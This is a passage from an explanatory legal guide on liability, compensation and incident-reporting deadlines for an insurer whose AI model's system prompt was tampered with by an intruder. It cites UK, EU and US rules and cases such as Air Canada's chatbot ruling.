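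The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is the most specific about tampering. It recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works, and it calls for operators to be able to restore a known good state. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. Following the standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, but an operator with no record of who changed its prompt would struggle to justify ignoring both documents.

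Ignoring guidance isn't automatically negligent, and following it isn't a complete defence. In a famous American case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though few tugs had them. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if

B < PL

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. With Northmoor's original 35 administrator accounts and the illustrative 1% yearly risk for each, the chance of at least one takeover was 29.7%. If a takeover cost policyholders £100,000, the expected loss would be £29,700 a year. Hardware keys for everyone cost at most £3,000, so they would be worth buying even if they prevented only about one takeover in ten. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and English courts weigh the same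 factors without the formula, but it shows why cheap controls are the hardest to excuse leaving out.

A few American states give legal protection to companies that follow recognised security frameworks. Ohio, for example, gives them a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach. The defence concerns stolen personal information, so it might not help an operator whose assistant gave false answers.

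### Who compensates the person harmed

The intruder is liable in principle but is often abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. The person harmed will usually turn to the operator.

The closest decided case involved an ordinary error. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. After an attack, an operator could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that a criminal had defeated its precautions. The strength of that defence would depend on its security controls and how long the false answer stayed online.

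An operator isn't always liable for what a malicious employee does. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge, not doing his job. By the same reasoning, Northmoor might escape liability for an editor who sabotaged the prompt out of spite. It could still be liable for its own failure to prevent one person from changing the prompt single-handedly.

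The policyholder who threw away broken fence panels may not need to prove negligence. Northmoor could accept the claim without photographs. If it refused, a British policyholder could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable.

A new EU law makes some claims easier. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Three of its rules are especially relevant to tampering:

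- A court deciding whether a product is defective considers safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.
- A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw, also contributed to the harm.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

An operator without usable logs could therefore find the case hard to defend.

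The directive covers death, injury, some psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A patient injured by a dangerous dose could have a claim if the dose was recommended by an assistant that had been tampered with. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a policyholder who lost an insurance payment would have to rely on contract law, negligence or another national rule.

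It is also unclear whether a false answer counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The operator of a tampered assistant could argue that its answers are also just information. That argument is weaker than it was for the newspaper, because the software itself generates the answer, and altered software is much easier to call defective than a newspaper that contains a mistake.

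If a supplier was at fault, for example because it sold a gateway with a serious flaw, the operator may be able to recover some of its losses from the supplier. Many software contracts limit such claims, so the operator should check the limit before an attack.

### Reporting deadlines for one incident

Suppose Northmoor also sells home insurance in Ireland through a subsidiary that uses the same assistant. An intruder with two editors' stolen logins puts the false sentence about fences into the prompt, then opens some Irish policyholders' conversations. Northmoor discovers the edit and the access at 3 p.m. on a Friday.

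The table shows who would have to report what under the main rules. In Britain, Northmoor would also have to tell its financial regulators about a serious incident. Some of the first deadlines are so short that Northmoor should prepare a brief first notice in advance and fill in the details later.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident, such as malicious access to systems behind an important function that could lead to data loss | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery; further reports follow | Probably yes, by 3 p.m. on Saturday, although insurers can usually wait until noon on the next working day |
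| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Probably yes, by 3 p.m. on Monday, because the intruder opened conversations; Britain has the same deadline |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then about a month | No, but the cloud company might have to report if the intruder had broken into its own systems |
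| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No, but the gateway's maker would have to report if the intruder had exploited a flaw in it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | No, because home insurance isn't listed as high-risk |
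| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk | 5 days | No, because the duty falls on the developers of such models |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to or modification of a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No, because Northmoor isn't a frontier developer and only the prompt changed |
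| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No, for the same reasons |
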